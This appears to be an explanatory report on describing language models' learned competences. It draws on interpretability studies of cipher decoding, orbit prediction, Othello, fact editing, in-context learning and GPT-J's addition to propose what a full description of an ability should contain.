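GPT-4 may have made its cipher errors despite having a general decoding procedure, because a separate tendency to produce common phrases sometimes overrode it. *Language Models as Models of Language* mentions interference between circuits as a possible reason to discount some errors, and the modular network shows that such interference can happen. This explanation is compatible with the position of McCoy and colleagues, who claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models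 can't do them.

For the shift of 13, though, Millière and Rathkopf's own test supports the opposite conclusion. The tendency towards probable text also helps GPT-4 succeed, because it can repair a slightly garbled decoding of an ordinary sentence. The same process that turns "chanted" into "changed" would also correct a garbled "chamged" to "changed". Some of the 51% therefore probably depends on this tendency. A cause that contributes to both the successes and the failures belongs to the ability, so these errors should count as part of GPT-4's competence at decoding when it answers directly.

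An intervention could overturn this verdict. If researchers weakened the tendency inside the model and accuracy rose on improbable messages without falling on probable ones, the tendency was only interfering with decoding. If accuracy fell on probable messages, the tendency was part of how the model decoded them.

The errors are more mixed when a model writes out its steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found that accuracy on shift ciphers generally fell as the shift grew, which they call a hallmark of noisy reasoning. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, all of them succeed with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.99, that is 97% for 3 steps and 88% for 13. This decline is the closest result in the cipher experiments to the human lapses that Chomsky set aside, because a sound rule carried out by an unreliable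 process would fail in this way.

But noise doesn't explain all the errors. Accuracy was also higher for probable messages, and it jumped at a shift of 13, even though 13 needs the most steps of any shift if one can count in either direction. A single experiment can therefore contain both errors that mask a rule and errors that show the model is using something other than the rule.

Whether "changed" is an error depends on the function we attribute to the model. If that function is to predict what people usually write in that sentence, "changed" is an excellent guess. It is wrong only as a decoding of the message, which was the task given in the prompt.

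### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long analysed abilities as conditionals. On the simplest version, to say that someone can swim is to say that they would swim if they tried. A version for machine learning has to work without assuming that models literally try to do things. On this version, a model can do a task if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of cases whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and how the sampling program chooses tokens.

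Suppose a user tells a model to reply "95" to everything and then asks for 36 + 59. The model replies correctly without adding. We can check this by changing the question. If the model were adding, its answer should change when we replace 36 with 37, but not when we replace the plus sign with "plus". Here it would reply "95" both times, so its correct reply to the original question isn't evidence that it can add.

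The same check keeps irrelevant failures from counting. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 38 of the other 40 correctly, its accuracy is 38% overall but 95% on the questions it attempts. The second figure is the better guide to its ability, provided the 40 questions aren't all easy.

Ciphers expose a weakness in this check. It might discard Hamlet's speech as a non-attempt because the speech probably had little to do with the coded message, but a person who answered a cipher with Hamlet would have shown that they couldn't decode it. "Changed" is also hard to classify, because the coded letter that distinguishes it from "chanted" made no difference to the answer, although other changes to the message surely would have. If the check requires sensitivity to every relevant change, it will exclude errors that reveal the limits of an ability. Researchers therefore have to decide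 what counts as an attempt before they see which answers are wrong, and report how many answers they excluded.

Prompting fits the conditional account fairly well. A few worked examples can show the model which task to attempt, and asking it to reason in steps can make it more likely to succeed. The weights don't change in either case, so it is natural to say that a good prompt reveals an ability.

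Crediting the model with the ability becomes less natural as the prompt supplies more of the method. If a prompt includes a table that pairs every coded letter with its original, a model that decodes a shift of 10 has shown that it can use the table, but not that it could have worked out the pairs. The conditional account excludes prompts that let a model copy out the answer, but it doesn't specify how much of the method a prompt may supply. It seems better to include the help in the description of the ability, as we do when we say that someone can multiply large numbers on paper.

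Written reasoning also makes it harder to separate competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but can compute more when they write intermediate tokens. The ability then belongs to the model together with the text it writes. But the text doesn't have to describe the method the model uses. Quanta Magazine reports that one laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task, and that in another study strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Success after written reasoning can therefore show that a model has an ability without showing which rules it uses.

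### Revealed or added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the old one.

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests is the easier case. It rarely complies, but an unusual prompt or a little more training can often bring the behaviour back. On the conditional account, the model kept the ability and became less likely to attempt the task. The account would be harder to defend if, after training, no prompt could produce an attempt. Most people would then say that the model could no longer do the task, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it attempted it. One way to fix this is to also require that the model give a non-negligible probability to outputs that would count as an attempt.

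A gain in ability is harder to interpret. Suppose a model can't decode text shifted by 10 letters, but can after fine-tuning on 200 examples. If it can now also decode a shift of 7 without practising it, the examples probably gave it access to a more general procedure. If it can decode only a shift of 10, they may have taught it one new table of letters. Researchers should also train a randomly initialized network on the same 200 examples. If that network learns equally well, the ability came from the examples.

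Researchers could also look inside the original model. A general decoder should contain something that represents the size of the shift, and changing its value from 13 to 10 should move every decoded letter by three places. If that worked before fine-tuning, the procedure was already there and the model wasn't using it when asked. This is possible, since the modular addition network began to form its general method long before it did well on new sums.

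The question of whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or added it will often have no single answer. A model might already represent the order of the alphabet and be able to copy letters, but have no connection between the two until fine-tuning supplies one. The resulting ability would combine existing parts with a new connection.

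## What must a description of a learned competence contain?

Someone who learns that a language model can add two-digit numbers still doesn't know whether it can do so when a prompt spells the numbers out as words, whether its wrong answers are usually out by 1 or by 10, or whether it will still add after more training on something else. A full description of a learned competence should cover five things:

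- the function the model computes
- the inputs for which it computes that function
- the pattern of its errors
- the internal variables that carry the computation
- how the ability changes with further training

The list is this report's synthesis. None of the works discussed below proposes all five items, but each supports at least one.

### The function

It is easy to overstate what function a network has learned. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from laws that also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

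A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' next positions by training on 10 million simulated solar systems. It was very accurate on solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, to output the force on a planet instead of its position. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to

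m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A planet twice as far from the sun feels a quarter of the force. For our own solar system, the researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three didn't contain the distance at all. By contrast, when a simple method received the true masses, velocities and positions, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

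Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because such a program returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, but they are better evidence that the network had no single law of force it could easily use. The test with many systems was also rather hard, because a small planet's mass barely affects its path, so the network couldn't have learned the mass from orbits. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. The test on our solar system avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces for each planet so that only distance and direction mattered.

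None of this makes the predicted orbits less accurate. Ellipses are enough to predict every orbit in these simulations, which leave out the planets' pull on one another. The network's function is therefore to predict a planet's next position, and its success doesn't show that it also computes forces.

### The inputs

A claim about a function can't be tested until someone specifies which inputs it covers. The inputs people have already checked are rarely the ones they care about most. Geiger and colleagues accept a very permissive notion of what it takes to implement an algorithm, but they ask much more of a good explanation. They think it should "compactly and effectively describe the nature of the agent's competence", and that it is most helpful when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances.

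Geiger and colleagues return to the task of judging whether two pairs are alike. Suppose a child succeeds at this with shapes and faces, and can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work for arrows. If the child fails with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within some limited domain.

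A description of a learned competence must cover how new inputs are converted into a form the algorithm can use. A calculator that adds correctly still can't add Roman numerals if it has no way to turn XXXVII into the digits it works on. Similarly, a network could have a general procedure for comparing things but be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar notation.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict which of its answers will be right. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five tasks: naming the recipient in sentences like the one about John and Mary, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as giving prices in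 lira instead of dollars or adding typing errors, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Rewording the sentences about recipients, for instance, lowered it from 98% to 71%.

One standard predictor is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Another is a probe trained to recognise right answers from the model's activations. The researchers compared both with a method they call counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the model has computed the variables in its usual algorithm.

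In the recipient task, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model reads a sentence in a new language and answers with the first name. The researchers copy the variable from that run into the model's run on an English sentence that it correctly completes with the second name. If the model now gives the first name for the English sentence, the variable has the value it should have. They repeat the check with several English sentences, and the more often it works, the more likely they judge the original answer to be right.

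The table shows how well each method separated right answers from wrong ones after a change. The score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the score of the best version tried.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
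|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming the recipient, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, and confidence did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice result arises because the questions share little except their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them.

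The result for prices also depended on someone specifying which outputs count as which answer. A version that compared only the first few tokens of the output scored 0.624 in the new currency, no better than confidence did.

These results support Geiger and colleagues, since an algorithm found on one set of prompts helped predict success on others. Ideally, this part of a description would specify in advance the inputs on which the model will succeed, but counterfactual simulation checks one prompt at a time, after the model has processed it.

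### The pattern of errors

Huang and colleagues predict whether an answer is wrong, but not what the wrong answer will be. An accuracy score provides neither prediction. Someone checking a model's sums would want both, because an answer that is off by 10 needs a different check from one with the wrong last digit.

Errors can also show which distinctions a network ignores. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello and trained it further to report the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the board it reported frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Sometimes the network had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to work out the next move.

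They found the same tendency in a more general test. They repeatedly trained networks on 100 examples in which every board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and looked at how the networks labelled other boards. A network that distinguishes two boards should often label them differently. A transformer scored 0.63 (higher is better) at distinguishing boards that allowed different moves, but only 0.46 for boards that allowed the same moves.

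This describes the errors more usefully than the share of squares the network gets wrong. It predicts which mistakes are likely and fits the original training, which rewarded the network only for predicting moves. It is also compatible with the success of linear probes on Othello networks, because a network may hold information that it doesn't use when it learns something new.

To separate errors that belong to the ability from errors with other causes, researchers also need to know the internal variables.

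### The internal variables

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged Chomsky to say what makes one grammar the one that guides a speaker, if several grammars fit everything the speaker says and the speaker can't state any of them.

The philosopher Martin Davies's (1990) account of tacit knowledge suggests an answer for neural networks. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Davies distinguishes three ways a system can relate to a rule. It can store the rule explicitly, as a database might store "Paris is the capital of France". It can merely conform to the rule, meaning that its outputs happen to fit. Or it can have tacit knowledge of the rule, an intermediate case in which a single internal state is the common cause of all the outputs the rule covers, though the rule is not stored explicitly.

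Budding gives the example of a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". If the network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it reaches both answers through the same internal state, so changing that state changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower. A network that has memorised the sentences has a separate path for each, so changing one path changes only one answer. An intervention can therefore distinguish the two networks even though they complete these sentences identically.

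Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge in this sense. He thought sentences with related meanings must share some property that produces the same internal state each time. In a network, the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing is exactly the same in both. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close enough for the network to process them in the same way, and that language models give similar words similar patterns.

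Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited an MLP layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to rephrased sentences and mostly left other facts unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because later researchers found that edits in other layers worked about equally well.

An edit that inserts a new fact shows that one place in the network can control a whole family of answers, but the original fact may have reached those answers by several routes that the edit overrode. This objection applies less to swapping in a value that the model produces naturally, as in the change from Texas to California, or to removing the internal state and checking that the whole family of answers gets worse.

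The result of Davies's test also depends on which family of outputs we choose. Claude's lookup-table feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is a common cause of many answers, so it seems to pass the test, but it covers only one combination of last digits. If GPT-J adds by combining angles, a single mechanism covers every combination. A description should therefore include which outputs each variable affects and where the variable is.

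A common cause can also come too early in the process to explain much. Huang and colleagues found some states in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it would be right. They think the model easily computes these states whether or not it gets the answer right. In an addition problem, for example, the sum depends on a state that records the first number, but a model could represent 36 perfectly and still add it wrongly.

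### An argument for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers put too much weight on what they find inside models. They question claims that some internal state is a belief, a desire or an intention. Researchers usually support such a claim by listing what a belief, for example, does and then looking for a state that does those things.

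One objection to using a probe to identify beliefs is that it can't rule out close alternatives, such as acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Philosophers distinguish the two partly by how they respond to changing circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. Separating true statements from false ones in a fixed set of sentences doesn't test for these differences.

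One example comes from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark with a weak electric field and adjust the field when another fish's signal interferes. Scientists mapped this response in detail by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly resemble communication from other fish, while prey affect a small part of the body. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

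Friedman and Duede therefore recommend studying models' behaviour while varying their training, instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. The tests should be severe, meaning that a model without the ability would almost certainly fail them. In one study they cite, researchers asked models moral and political questions, let them debate or read about the topic, and asked again. Without looking inside the models, the researchers found that their stated views had shifted, and so had their choices when they had to act.

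The argument is strongest for states like belief, which philosophers define partly by what happens across contexts. Addition isn't defined that way, since 36 + 59 is 95 whatever is at stake. But two of the argument's points still apply to addition. A variable that researchers find using bare sums may not be the one the model uses in a word problem, and only tests on word problems could reveal this. Interpreters can also study a mechanism in detail while mistaking what it is for, as the scientists who studied the fish did.

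However, the argument doesn't justify leaving out the internal variables. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another, and they welcome the caution this requires. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's behaviour would carry over to new contexts, and using the model's internals usually gave better predictions than using its confidence. They also needed behavioural evidence, because their method starts from prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.

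### Change with further training

Geiger and colleagues point out that we often want to know what a system will do after it has learned more. A description that fits the current weights may be out of date after further training, so it should include some account of what that training would change.

For some small networks, researchers can predict such changes quite accurately. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied transformers that have to work out a task from examples in their input (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). In one experiment, the network sees a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. Training uses a fixed number of urns, each with its own mix of colours.

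The network could use either of two strategies. Suppose there are two colours and training uses only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. The network is given the sequence red, red, blue. A memorising strategy calculates how likely it is that the balls came from each known urn. The sequence has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under the first urn and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the second, so the first urn is four times as likely, with probability 0.8 against 0.2. The chance that the next ball is red is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A generalising strategy treats every possible mix as equally likely beforehand and estimates the chance of red from the counts, which gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

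The memorising strategy makes better predictions for the urns used in training, but it requires storing them all. The generalising strategy is simpler and also works for new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues predict the balance between them with the formula

log(M/G) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

M and G are the weights on the memorising and generalising strategies, and the network's prediction is the weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK measures how much more complex that strategy is. If the two terms on the right are equal, the weights are equal too, and the prediction for red in the example is 0.64.

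Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the loss term grows and the network can shift to memorising. This shift happens almost at once when there are few urns, because memorising them adds little complexity, but with many urns it may take so long that it never happens in practice.

The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data, then fitted three constants to the networks' predictions without using the networks' weights. In a version of the experiment based on linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions, and it did about as well on two other tasks, including the one with urns. It also correctly implied that the time before a network shifts to memorising increases more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last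 two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues knew both strategies before they began and tested the formula on sequences like those in training. For an ability like addition, someone would first have to list the candidate strategies and measure their complexity. The order of learning also varies. The network that learned to add modulo 113 memorised first and generalised later, the reverse of what happened with a moderate number of urns. It saw the same sums repeatedly and could get all of them right by either memorising or generalising.

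Fine-tuning can show which new abilities an existing one makes easier to learn. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more pieces on an Othello board. A network that had already learned to predict moves got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. But in the test with 100 arbitrary labels, the pretrained network was no better than the random one at giving the same label to different games that had reached the same board. Learning to predict moves therefore helped with one task about the board, but it did not make the board the basis for every new task.

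### The list for two-digit addition

GPT-J's addition is among the best-studied learned competences. The table applies the list to sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, drawing mostly on Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on helices. The last column shows what is missing from every addition study described in this report.

| Part of the description | What researchers have found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
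| Function | The sum of the two numbers, with 80.5% of answers correct | A rule that matches the wrong answers as well as the right ones |
| Inputs | Bare sums written in digits | Which other wordings and longer numbers the same method covers |
| Errors | Wrong answers are most often 10 too low or 10 too high, and needing to carry doesn't explain the low ones | Which particular sums will fail, and with what answer |
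| Internal variables | Helices for the two numbers and for their sum, and the layers that handle them | How the model combines two helices into one |
| Further training | Nothing for GPT-J, though in Pythia the partial rules built up gradually during training | A forecast of what more training would change |

The function is the most complete entry because people understood addition long before they trained GPT-J. For inputs, researchers could apply Huang and colleagues' method directly by taking the helix for the sum from a word problem, inserting it into a bare addition problem and seeing whether the answer changes to match. If this worked only when GPT-J solved the word problem correctly, the same variable would probably be responsible in both settings.

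The entry on further training is incomplete because the step between the helices is missing. Suppose someone fine-tuned GPT-J on a few false sums in which 6 and 9 make 16, such as 36 + 59 = 96. If the model looks up last digits in a table, the mistake should spread to 16 + 29, which uses the same table entry, but not to 17 + 28, which has the same answer but uses a different entry. If the model combines angles by a general formula, it would be hard to change the result for 6 and 9 without also changing the results for other pairs of digits. Researchers can't say how far the mistake would spread until they know which method GPT-J uses.
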